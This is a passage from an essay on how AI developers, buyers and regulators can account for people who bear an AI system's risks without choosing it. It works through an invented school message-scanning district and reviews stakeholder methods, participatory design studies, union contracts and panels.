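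A vendor's records would be more informative than another round of interviews. Most software companies keep a list of reported faults, with the dates each was reported and fixed. The list would show whether a company fixes faults that annoy administrators in a week but takes a year to fix faults that hurt students, whatever its staff say about priorities. It would still miss faults that nobody reported, and most students have no way to report one.

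### When people inside speak up for people outside

People inside organisations sometimes act for those who aren't paying. Nearly all of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as mediators between their company and people outside it, and nearly half wished that management would consult more widely. That self-description is flattering, and the example quoted in the paper is about balancing managers' wishes against the expectations of end users, not of people who never use the system. But it is hard to see why so many would want wider consultation if they felt no concern for people outside the company.

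Professionals who use AI on other people's cases have more room to act on such feelings. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector between October 2023 and October 2024 about why a professional might not use an available AI tool. Some were practitioners and others were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. Possible harm to patients or clients was one of the reasons they gave.

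Six of the 16 participants mentioned that AI could bring bias or stereotypes into decisions. A public-health worker had asked a model to explain vaccines to different communities, and it suggested a football match for Latino readers and a bulletproof vest for Black readers. A later version no longer did this. A participant in law objected that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but not a score. In medicine, one participant said the option with the best statistics could be worse for a particular patient.

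Concern for people who didn't choose the software can also count in favour of AI. Lawyers who use AI to search documents faster can charge their clients less, and doctors liked tools that put medical text into words a patient could follow.

Self-interest and concern for others often lead to the same decision, which makes the motive hard to establish. A doctor who ignores a doubtful recommendation protects the patient and also avoids a malpractice claim. One participant said that a doctor who is liable for the outcome wouldn't want instructions from an algorithm unless someone else took over the liability. Which motive is stronger may not matter to the patient as long as both lead the doctor to check the recommendation. But if the law protected doctors who followed the software, only concern for the patient would give them a reason to overrule it.

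Yu and colleagues recruited only people in the United States who already had experience with AI. Their interviews record the reasons people gave, not how often they declined to use a tool. The teachers in Salinas who wouldn't use an AI grader are a small example of people actually refusing.

Such refusals protect people only if the professional is free to make them. UnitedHealth's staff reportedly risked discipline if they strayed too far from the software's predictions. A school counsellor can spare a student a bad week by closing an alert on her own judgement, but not if the district makes her call the parents every time.

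## Methods for representing absent people in design decisions, and tests of them

Students would be safer if they didn't have to depend on a sympathetic counsellor. Several methods bring students' interests into the design work instead. The vendor's team could apply most of these methods in a day or two without speaking to a student, but the team would then supply most of the answers itself.

### The three-party model

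In 2007, Hermansson and Hansson built a three-party model from the roles mentioned earlier: being exposed to a risk, benefiting from it and deciding about it. They paired the parties and arrived at seven questions. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) explains the questions and applies the model to nuclear power. An honest team might answer the seven questions like this for the invented district.

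| Question | Answer in the district |
|---|---|
| 1. How much do the risk-bearers benefit? | Each student has about a 1 in 1,100 chance a year of being in danger and found. Teachers gain little. |
| 2. Is the spread of risks and benefits fair? | Disputed. Students learning English have 5% of the accounts and half of the false alarms. |
| 3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Partly. The district could spend some of its yearly gain on counsellors or on repairing the harm of false alarms. |
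| 4. How much do the risk-bearers decide? | Students decide nothing. Parents can vote for the school board. |
| 5. Do they have all the relevant information? | Not unless the district publishes its false-alarm rate. |
| 6. Are there risk-bearers whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, such as next year's students and many friends at other schools. |
| 7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's risk? | Yes. The district gains $140,000 a year after paying for the software and its own share of the harm. |

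The team can answer most of these questions from documents, but not question 2. Hermansson and Hansson left open which moral theory to use to judge fairness. A team that adds up everyone's gains and one that starts from individual rights could therefore agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about the purchase.

Question 7 is about trust. A district that saves money by scanning students may be telling the truth when it says the scan is for their safety, but parents have good reason to ask for the figures.

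Thinking in terms of the three parties can also change a rule. One of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles requires any facility that creates radiation risks to "yield an overall benefit". Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand rewrite it so that the people living near the facility must benefit, in money or in kind. The original wording would let the district count its own savings, while the new one would require it to show how students benefit.

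The questions also help when total risk falls but some risk shifts from one group to another. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patented method for positioning a self-driving car in its lane. When the car is between a large truck and a small car, the method leaves more room for the truck, probably because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and none of them agreed to that. A team that calculated only total risk would see an improvement, but answering questions 2 and 4 would require it to consider the people in the small cars.

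### Ethical risk analysis

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns the three roles into a procedure. The team first lists the people concerned and records who is exposed, who benefits and who decides. It then identifies ethically problematic combinations of these roles. Third, it weighs risks and benefits for individuals and analyses how these are distributed, what rights people have and who has power over whom. Hansson intends this to supplement an ordinary risk analysis, so someone still has to estimate how often the scanner is wrong.

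The first step depends on thinking of the right people. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe one way to find them, by mapping the process in which the AI system will operate. If the vendor's team traces an alert from a student's account to a patrol car, it will find the police dispatcher and the friend whose message set off the alert. The method can still miss people. A case study of AI-designed surgical tools used it to identify eight groups, including the people who 3D-print the tools, but did not identify the patient's family.

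For the second step, Hansson draws the roles as three overlapping circles, which gives seven possible positions. The diagram classifies each person separately, whereas Wolff's five arrangements, described earlier, classify a whole decision.

| Exposed | Benefits | Decides | Example in the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | **Warning:** a friend at another school whose messages are in a scanned account |
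| No | Yes | Yes | **Warning:** a superintendent who signs the contract and can spend the savings |
| Yes | Yes | No | A student with a scanned account |
| Yes | No | Yes | A teacher who votes for the purchase and will lose afternoons to false alarms |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A school board member whose own child has an account |
| No | Yes | No | An administrator who saves time but had no say in the purchase |
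| No | No | Yes | A state official who has to approve the contract |

The friend bears a risk that other people chose and gains nothing from it. The superintendent has a reason to accept more risk than the people who bear it would. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) looked for both positions in a real industry, that of rollups, which are services that bundle transactions to make the Ethereum blockchain cheaper to use. In 111 of 129 projects (86%), the operators could change the underlying program instantly, before users had time to withdraw their money.

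Few of the 32 incidents that Ishmaev and colleagues collected involved an instant change, and 19 were outages or similar disruptions. The researchers still gave instant changes a high priority, because users could lose a great deal and would have no way out. A map of roles can therefore reveal a danger before it has hurt anyone, which an incident count can't do. But the map doesn't show how likely the danger is, so a team could spend months on one that never materialises. The obvious remedy for rollups, a delay that lets users leave first, would do little for students, who have to keep their accounts even if they get a month's notice that the scanner will become more sensitive.

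The positions also depend on yes-or-no answers that a team can skew. It could move the friend out of the first warning position by arguing that she benefits because the software might catch a student who means to hurt her. Ishmaev and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that someone who saves a little on one transaction while risking all the money she has moved is in effect close to having exposure alone. But they don't say how large a benefit has to be to count, so a vendor that wants a map without warnings will count small ones.

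#### Weighing it for one student at a time

The third step shows that the result for students learning English differs from the district's average. With the point values used earlier, and if nobody would have found the 18 students otherwise, the average student can expect to gain 9 points a year and lose 1. A student learning English has ten times the average risk of a false alarm. Assuming she is as likely as anyone else to be in danger and found, she can expect to gain 9 points and lose 10, so software that is very good for the average student is slightly bad for her.

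The analysis of rights would cover the private messages and the lack of any way to contest a flag. The analysis of power could draw on political theory, as Douglas and colleagues do. They describe people who can't make decisions about an AI system as dependent on those who can, and at risk of domination, which means being harmed by decisions they have no say in. They argue that the decision-makers' responsibilities, such as having to account for their choices, keep dependence from turning into domination. In the district, administrators would at least have to explain the sensitivity setting to families.

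The four analyses can support different decisions, and the procedure has no formula for combining them, so even after learning exactly who loses from the scanner, the team would still have to decide whether to sell it.

### Value sensitive design and the ethical matrix

In value sensitive design, Friedman and colleagues recommend that a team first identify the direct and indirect stakeholders, then list the benefits and harms for each group, and then connect each benefit or harm to a value such as privacy or fairness. The team next defines the important values carefully and looks for conflicts between them. Alongside this conceptual work, it studies real people and examines how the technology supports or undermines each value.

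How designers define a value can change how many people they count as affected. A student who stops writing honestly to a friend has suffered a harm, and the value at stake is privacy. If she loses her privacy when the software scans a message, the district invades the privacy of 20,000 students. If she loses it only when a person reads the message, the number falls to about 218, plus whoever wrote to them. The vendor has an obvious reason to prefer the second definition, so it helps to ask students what they mean by privacy.

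When values conflict, Friedman and colleagues suggest treating the conflict as a constraint on the design instead of choosing one value over the other. The vendor's team might require a counsellor to read each alert before anyone calls the police. That would spare some wrongly flagged students a police visit without ignoring anyone in danger, although it could delay help in an emergency. But with the vendor's current detector, the strict setting in the earlier table misses four more students in danger than the original one, and changing who reads the alerts won't help those four because the detector doesn't flag them.

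A team that wants a quick overview can put the conceptual part on one page with Ben Mepham's *ethical matrix*, which has groups of people in rows and moral principles in columns. Mepham's usual principles are well-being, autonomy and fairness. The matrix began as a way to assess biotechnology in food production, and Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, describe how others later adapted it for data science.

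| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in danger | The software finds 18 and misses two | Adults step in without asking them | The software may miss some groups more often |
| Students who are fine | About 200 have a false alarm | They can't refuse the scan | Those learning English have ten times the average risk |
| Teachers | They lose afternoons | They may avoid assigning grim stories | Nobody pays them for the time |
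| Administrators | They have less drudgery | They choose the sensitivity | Nobody scans their accounts |

If the team puts all students in one row, the 18 rescues and the 200 false alarms end up in the same cell, and a reader may think they cancel out. The matrix also doesn't weight its twelve cells, although one may include a death and another a lost afternoon. Two people can therefore accept every entry and still reach opposite conclusions about the software.

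In ECHO, Tantalaki and colleagues replace the principles with five types of bias, such as unrepresentative training data. This helps a developer trace a harm to a particular decision. But a scanner can correctly identify a private message and send it to the principal without being biased in any of the five ways, so a team that used only those columns could leave out the students' most basic objection.

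### An argument with a stopping rule

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety engineers write them for systems such as aircraft. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from safety to ethics. The top-level claim in its argument is that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

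To support the claim, the team fills in three tables for each affected group. They cover the group's benefits, the risks that remain after precautions, and the limits on its members' control over their own lives. The team then reads across all three and has to eliminate certain problems:

- No group may bear only risk.
- A group that bears risk and gets only a minimal benefit must get more benefit or some other compensation.
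- The system must not unduly restrict the autonomy of anyone at risk.

Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that if the team can't eliminate them, deploying the system would not be ethically acceptable. The other methods help a team describe a conflict but don't include a rule for when to stop.

In the district, friends at other schools fail the first test. The vendor could make the scanner ignore messages from outside accounts, but the scanner would then miss some threats. Teachers get little benefit, so the district might pay them for the lost afternoons. The team must next check whether the system entrenches existing inequalities. The false alarms among students learning English would be hard to defend on that test.

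The table of benefits could be the hardest to complete. Porter and colleagues want evidence that each benefit is likely, and they quote Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The 18 rescues in the invented district are assumed. Real vendors mostly rely on their own counts of lives saved, and anyone writing an honest assurance case would have to say so.

The team then discusses any trade-offs that remain after these checks with the people affected, or with representatives those people trust. The participants propose changes until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. That could take a very long time if the participants include both a parent who has lost a child and a parent whose child was handcuffed. Porter and colleagues want participants to look for a result they could justify to one another, so that the most powerful party can't simply hold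 out. They acknowledge that what counts as an undue restriction and how much psychological harm is tolerable are still open questions.

The worked example is an imaginary robo-taxi service, whose agreement might include retraining for human taxi drivers. It shows how the argument fits together, but not whether a company would accept an unwelcome conclusion. A vendor that writes its own assurance case wants to sell the product, but the written argument would at least give an outsider specific claims to challenge.

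### Tests of tools that prompt teams to think of other people

*Farsight* (2024) reports an experiment with a tool for people who build applications on language models. The tool takes a developer's prompt and generates a tree of possible uses, the people each use might affect, and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit and extend the tree.

The 42 participants, recruited through Google, had experience writing prompts. Each first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then worked on a program that detects toxic text, using the full tool, a lighter version, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with a list of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, they listed possible harms from an article summariser, again without help.

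| Help in the middle task | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 14 | +2.4 |
| Lighter version | 14 | +3.0 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.1 |

Practice alone probably doesn't explain the increase, since people who had used the guide didn't improve. The full tool also had the largest effect on whether participants considered people who don't use the product. The researchers suggest this is because it showed participants affected people they hadn't expected, whereas the lighter version named only one direct stakeholder for each use. If they are right, developers learn more from a surprising example than from an instruction to think broadly.

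The quality of the harms that participants identified is less clear. Seven raters, four of whom also wrote the paper, scored the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms without knowing which tool each participant had used. The average scores hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that quality had stayed the same. But the raters barely agreed. Their weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. With scores this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

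Nobody followed the participants back to their own projects, so we don't know whether any design decision changed. The closest evidence is that one participant said they would rethink whether the feature was worth developing. Participants also disagreed about whose harm counts. When the tool suggested that students without a maths-tutoring app might feel left behind, some found this crucial, while others argued against considering people who don't use the product. A longer list of affected people won't persuade a developer who thinks half of it is irrelevant. The study is also nearly three years old, and a current model would probably identify more affected people and give better examples.

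#### Students judging scenarios

Tantalaki and colleagues tested ECHO with 251 students from two European universities, most of them with a technical background. They wrote 40 short scenarios about biased AI, one for each combination of two settings (medical diagnosis and hiring), five types of bias and four roles. After an hour's lecture, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two likely harms for each from a list. On average, about a dozen students responded to each scenario, while GPT-4 responded to all 40.

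The harms participants chose varied with the bias and the context, which suggests that a standard checklist won't fit every product. The experiment compared settings, biases and roles, but it did not compare ECHO with another method. No development team took part, so no design decision could change. The experiment also measured what young, technically trained people think would happen to a patient or a job applicant, and their background may be closer to the developers' than to the patients'.

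The choice of roles limited the answers too. GPT-4 proposed a long list, and the researchers cut it to four per setting. For diagnosis, they kept the patient, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. These four don't include a doctor who has to act on a wrong diagnosis or the patient's family.

#### Language models playing the people affected

A team can also use a language model, rather than its own imagination, to represent absent people. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to list stakeholders in three invented systems, such as surgeons, patients and family members for a medical one. A language model then predicted which risks from a standard IBM list applied to each role. To make the results depend less on wording, the researchers reworded each description in six ways and kept a risk only if it appeared in every rewording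 that produced any risks. They counted a conflict whenever two roles differed over a risk.

The roles disagreed on 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 in self-driving cars and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis. An interactive diagram shows who disagrees with whom and the reasons the model generated, but it doesn't resolve the disagreements.

These rates are weak evidence that the roles have different concerns. Requiring the model to name a risk in all six rewordings removes accidental risks, but it can also create disagreements by chance. Suppose the model names a certain risk in 90% of rewordings, whichever role it plays. If the rewordings are independent, it will name the risk in all six only about 53% of the time. Two roles with identical views would then appear to conflict about half the time, and among nine roles there would almost always appear to be a conflict.

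Yadav and colleagues had no human participants, so they compared the simulated roles' views only with one another, not with those of real patients or drivers. No team used the results to design anything. In the fraud case, one of the nine roles produced no risks under any wording, and the researchers dropped it from the results. If a real group of bank customers had nothing to say about a fraud detector, the reason would be worth investigating.

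#### From longer lists to different products

All three experiments measured what people or models could think of, which may not lead to action. In Madaio and colleagues' workshops with real teams, described earlier, no team had met to discuss its fairness plan by the time the researchers returned. A more useful experiment would randomly assign a tool to half of a company's product teams and then compare what the two groups released. For school scanners, the researchers could check the default sensitivity, whether students can contest a flag, and whether anyone had measured false alarms among students learning English.

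### Imagining people and asking them

A team that tries to imagine a student's perspective may only reproduce its own. One participant in the *Farsight* study realised that they had been thinking from a very American point of view and had never considered that a government might use the feature to monitor their phone. A language model can broaden the team's perspective, but its output also reflects assumptions, and every vendor that uses the same model will get similar ones.

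Some effects are also hard for designers to predict without knowing the people affected. A thoughtful designer might have predicted that some students in Lawrence would stop reporting worrying messages from friends, but the student editor who described this didn't have to predict it, because she knew the students.

Some people can't be consulted at all. A six-year-old can't say what she will want to keep private at fifteen, and next year's students may not have moved to the district yet. Most importantly, the vendor can't ask the student whom the software will miss, because nobody can identify her in advance and she may die before the school year ends. A team that listens only to the people it can reach will hear from many students with false alarms and very few in serious danger, so it may set the threshold for alerts too high. Imagining what the missed student would say is a poor substitute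 for hearing from her, but it is better than leaving her out.

That argument applies only to people nobody can reach. It doesn't excuse the vendor from asking the 200 students with false alarms, whose names the district has. A team can easily say "we can't consult them" when it means that consulting them would take a month. Even when the team has to imagine someone, it can often find a person with similar experience, such as a former student who got through a crisis at fifteen.

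A team could also test how well it predicts students' concerns. Before talking to any students, it would list every concern it expects them to have. An independent interviewer would then speak to 30 students who had a false alarm and count how many of their concerns were on the list. The team could place some trust in its guesses about the students it can't reach if it had predicted nearly all of these concerns, but it shouldn't rely on those guesses if it had predicted only a third.

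## Giving risk-bearers a say: panels, unions and purchasing committees

A vendor that interviews 30 wrongly flagged students will learn what they object to, but it can still sell the scanner unchanged. How much the students benefit from being interviewed depends on what the vendor or the district must do in response.

### Four levels of power

In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described eight levels of citizen involvement as rungs on a ladder, which *The Right to AI* (2025) summarises. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to educate or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may speak but officials still decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Four levels are enough for a school purchase.

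| Level | Example in the invented district | What the district can do if people object |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Families get an email with the scanner's false-alarm rate | Carry on |
| Consulted | A student panel comments on the sensitivity setting | Carry on |
| Sharing the decision | Teachers, parents and students have four of nine votes on a purchasing committee | Win a majority of the committee |
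| Holding a veto | The purchase needs the student panel's consent | Change the plan or drop it |

The subject of the decision also matters. Students with a veto over the wording of a privacy notice have less control over their own risk than students with one vote in nine on whether to buy the scanner.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* proposes a shorter ladder, on which people need information before they can consent, and need both before they can shape the result. That seems right for consent, since a parent who has never seen a scanner's false-alarm rate can't meaningfully agree to its use. But people can also have power before they have information. A panel with a veto could refuse every scanner until the vendor disclosed its false-alarm rate. Companies selling monitoring software currently don't disclose theirs.

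Hansson worried that giving everybody a veto ends in stalemate. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise in Indian land law. For some acquisitions on behalf of private companies, 80% of the affected families have to consent, so one family can't block a project but slightly more than a fifth of them can. The same rule in the district would not protect students learning English. They have 5% of the accounts, so the district could reach 80% even if all their families refused. A separate vote for each badly affected group would solve that problem, but it would also let a small group stop the use of software that might be saving other students' lives.

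### Where AI projects stand on the ladder

*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and found that most projects informed or consulted people instead of sharing control with them. Many of the papers it reviewed were so vague that it was hard to tell how much power the participants had.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. It placed each on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project, and most were at the consulting end.

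| What the project did | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Asked participants about the user interface | 80 |
| Took their input on the model, such as its features or decision threshold | 8 |
| Involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let them rule out AI | 0 |
| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |

The second row matters most for a scanner, because it includes the threshold.

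The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because if participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would have had no AI system to describe and its paper would not have been in the sample. Still, Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who said that discussion was often limited to how, rather than whether, to deploy AI. These authors had chosen to work with participants, so ordinary product teams probably share even less power. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Another, who worked on social welfare, said that children were stakeholders too but had no say because the law doesn't let them make decisions.

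### A food charity that put its algorithm to a vote

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. They helped donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff build an algorithm to recommend a recipient for each donation. Staff had been choosing recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more fairly could mean longer drives, since donors are often in wealthier areas.

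Each participant first built a model of their own judgement. They answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation, given facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last delivery. A program then estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten thought the program's model represented them better and five preferred their own rules.

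For each new donation, every model ranks all possible recipients, and the *Borda rule* turns the rankings into points. If there are *m* recipients, the one in position *k* gets *m − k* points. In Lee and colleagues' example, one voter ranks three options *a, b, c* and another ranks them *b, c, a*. Option *a* gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, *b* gets 1 + 2 = 3 and *c* gets 0 + 1 = 1, so *b* wins. The rule tends to favour an option that most voters rank fairly high over one that some put first and others put last.

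All but one of the participants thought the weight of a person's vote should depend on their role, and the researchers used the average of the weights they proposed. Each group then divided its votes evenly among its members' models.

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
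| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Participants gave staff the largest voting share because staff run the whole operation, and even the donors put donors last or joint last. But these shares are a poor guide to power. If each group voted as a bloc on a choice between two recipients, staff would win with the support of any one other group. Recipient organisations, with 24%, would have no more power than donors, with 11%. In practice the members of a group often disagreed, which makes staff less dominant.

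The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. *WeBuildAI* measures inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the staff's actual choices to 42 under the algorithm. The median distance also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more of the food went to poorer areas.

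This was a simulation, so no volunteer had to accept the new routes. It also compared the algorithm with busy staff, who tended to pick recipients they had used recently, not with an algorithm designed by the researchers alone. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. Much of the gain in equality could therefore have come from having a computer choose from all the recipients each time, whoever set the weights.

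There is better evidence that the staff learned from participation. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave just as much weight to recipients' needs. All the participants said that being included made the algorithm seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and income.

The partnership was real, but it was mostly among organisations and helpers. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the charity operated, and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them. The charity's staff still made the final choice from the algorithm's top twelve recipients.

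*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) objects that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. The school scanner illustrates one reason, which is that whoever chooses the options on the ballot can decide the result. Suppose administrators have 46 of 100 votes and prefer the sensitive setting, then the original, then the strict one, while everyone else has the reverse order. Under the Borda rule, the strict setting wins with 108 points, against 100 for the original and 92 for the sensitive one. If "no scanner" is added to the ballot, and administrators rank it last while everyone else ranks it first, it wins with 162 points to the strict setting's 154.

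### Teachers on purchasing committees

Administrators usually select and approve AI products in American schools, and teachers who want a main role in technology decisions are largely shut out, according to *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026).

According to CFT, the California teachers' union, the Salinas district that tried the AI grader also spent over $500,000 on virtual-reality headsets and a learning platform, with licences at about $250,000 a year. Managers bought them without input from staff, who later found that the lessons didn't match state standards. Each school had only enough headsets for one classroom. A teacher on a purchasing committee could have checked a few lessons against the standards before the district signed. CFT wants teachers, other staff, students and parents to take part in approving AI for classrooms.

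A single vote may not be enough, because software changes after a district buys it. Staff at the Los Angeles community colleges told CFT that AI monitoring had started appearing in programs they already used for work. Microsoft Teams, for instance, reminded people to return to their desks when a laptop's camera detected no activity for a few minutes. A committee can't reject a feature that doesn't exist yet, so it would need the right to vote again when a vendor adds one.

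#### What teachers look for

Demszky and colleagues brought together 61 maths educators from 22 states for two days in June 2025. The participants tried ChatGPT on problems from their own teaching, argued about the results, and wrote rubrics for judging classroom AI. The researchers sorted the 211 criteria from 55 teachers' rubrics into 18 types.

| Criterion | Teachers who included it (of 55) |
|---|---|
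| Cites sources and admits uncertainty | 27 |
| Is accurate | 26 |
| Is accessible to students with different needs | 26 |
| Saves time | 20 |
| Makes students do the thinking | 20 |
| Is fair and unbiased | 16 |
| Leaves the teacher in control | 8 |
| Protects privacy | 1 |

These teachers were clearly thinking about their students as well as their own workload, but only one mentioned privacy. The researchers suggest that the others assumed their district had already checked it. If the district's lawyers assume that the teachers on the committee will raise any problem with students' data, nobody checks the data protections. The participants might well have thought of privacy sooner if they had been judging a scanner instead of classroom tools.

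About three-quarters of the group placed themselves at the unsceptical end of a five-point scale, although the organisers had looked for a range of views. One instructional coach recalled a strong opponent who softened during the discussions from "a negative five" to "maybe a two or three". He may have learned something, but a vendor could also run such an event to win people over. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* reports that Corbett and colleagues found numerous projects that tried to "fix" participants' opinions. No district had promised to buy according to the teachers' criteria, so the teachers' involvement counts as consultation on the four-level scale.

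### AI clauses in teachers' contracts

A union contract binds the district, but a panel's advice does not. Unions were also early users of participatory design. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* traces the method to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers to influence conditions in factories.

The best-known union contract clauses on AI come from Hollywood, where writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the threat to their jobs. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI. A teachers' contract could say that nobody has to use an AI grader, or that the district may not discipline a teacher over a score she can't check. CFT's committees have drafted recommendations for contract language on AI. In CFT's 2026 poll, 87% of members said it was important for the union to seek protection from AI monitoring.

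A union bargains for its members, and students aren't members. In the invented district, the teachers' union might agree to the student scanner if the district stopped using software to score teachers. That deal would benefit teachers but wouldn't help a wrongly flagged student. The two groups do share some interests. For example, teachers who lose afternoons to false alarms have their own reason to bargain for fewer of them.

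### The union's training academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the national union to which CFT belongs, has taken a different approach. Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) report in *Relief or displacement?* that the union announced a $23 million partnership with leading AI companies to train about 400,000 educators, or less than $60 each. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund its training academy.

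One objection is that these companies want schools as customers, so a course they pay for may teach teachers how to use a chatbot well but spend little time on when to refuse one. After Anthropic gave teachers free access to a premium version of its chatbot in July 2026, CFT raised a similar concern, questioning the company's motives for offering it to an entire profession.

AFT's ten-point plan on AI, as CFT describes it, says that big technology companies should pay their fair share towards education, including for research into good practice. One could reply on that basis that it is better for the companies to pay for training than for schools to. But a donor who dislikes the course can stop giving, whereas a government that taxes a company can spend the money on teaching people to avoid its products. The curriculum would be a fairer test of the academy's independence than its list of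 donors. A teacher should leave knowing how to ask a vendor for a false-alarm rate and what to do if the vendor won't give one.

Even an excellent course wouldn't give teachers a say in which AI platform their district chooses. Dangol and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers in a large district that had adopted an AI platform for its staff. The teachers welcomed the time it saved, worried about handing over the intellectual and personal parts of their work, and set their own limits on using it. They could set those limits because they were free to use the platform less, but the district had chosen it.

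### Who sits on a student or parent panel

Drawing names at random is a common way to make a panel representative, but a small panel is even more likely than a survey to miss rare harms. In the invented district, a random panel of 30 students has about a 74% chance of including nobody who had a false alarm that year. The district would have to reserve seats for such students and let them speak without having to tell classmates why they were there.

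Asking for volunteers has a different bias. 412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts, and the researchers answered replies in the order they arrived. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who described their education had at least a bachelor's degree. If the school district emails families in English, it will probably hear least from the parents of English learners, the students who get the most false alarms. Choosing people by hand, which one of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described as "just talk to some of your friends", can be even worse.

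Pay affects who can attend. Lee and colleagues paid people $10 an hour to help design an algorithm, while Dangol and colleagues paid teachers $75 for an interview of about an hour. Unpaid panels are common enough that critics call participation free labour for the developer. A panel of 12 people that met for two hours a month over ten months would work 240 hours and cost $6,000 at $25 an hour. That is about a thirtieth of the staff savings the invented district has left after paying for the software.

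### Participation as cover

*Power to the People?* (2022) quotes Arnstein's description of participation without a redistribution of power as "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and warns that such participation can hide an unequal relationship. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI projects that run a survey or a single consultation, or publish a transparency report, without giving anyone an enforceable right to influence the result.

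A late consultation can even hurt the people who attend. Suppose the district signs a three-year contract in May, invites parents to discuss the scanner in September, and then tells the school board that it consulted them. A parent who opposed the purchase may be worse off than if she had stayed home, because her attendance counts as evidence of support.

Some of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees defended limited participation as better than none. They would be right if the September meeting produced a clearer notice to families, since parents who understand the notice can at least warn their children. But the district is wrong when it presents comments on the notice as approval of the scanner. It could avoid this by holding the meeting before it signs and publishing what parents recommended next to what it did.

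### Cases in which people changed or stopped a deployment

Data & Society (2023) cites evidence from several fields that public input can improve a project or lead to its rejection. For AI in schools, the clearest examples involve people with some leverage of their own rather than a panel that a district had invited to comment.

Houston's teachers had a union and a lawsuit, the Salinas teachers could refuse to use the AI grader, and the Lawrence students who won a promise of exemption ran a newspaper. Most students have none of these. The three cases also don't show what an official student or parent panel would achieve. To find out, researchers could compare districts where a panel votes before the purchase with similar districts where it only gives advice, and count how often the panel's objections changed the contract or the settings.

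Public opposition can also stop software that was meant to help people with little power. Lee and colleagues describe a program for setting school start times in Boston that its developers designed partly to reduce racial disparities. The program did not account for constraints that mattered to families, and the city dropped it after they objected. The families who objected may not have been the ones who would have gained from the new timetable.

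## Duties in law, standards and AI companies' own rules

People without a union or a newspaper to rely on may still have a legal right, or at least a published promise. Five questions help show how well it protects someone who bears an AI system's risks. Does the rule cover people who neither use the system nor pay for it? Who assesses the harm the system might do? Must anyone consult the people at risk? Who reads the assessment? What can a harmed person do?

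The table gives the answers for the European Union's AI Act, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and two voluntary guides, ISO/IEC 42005 and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It also covers state rules in Illinois and California, and the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave.

| Rules | Cover people who neither use nor pay? | Who writes the assessment? | Must they consult risk-bearers? | Who reads it? | What can a harmed person do? |
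|---|---|---|---|---|---|
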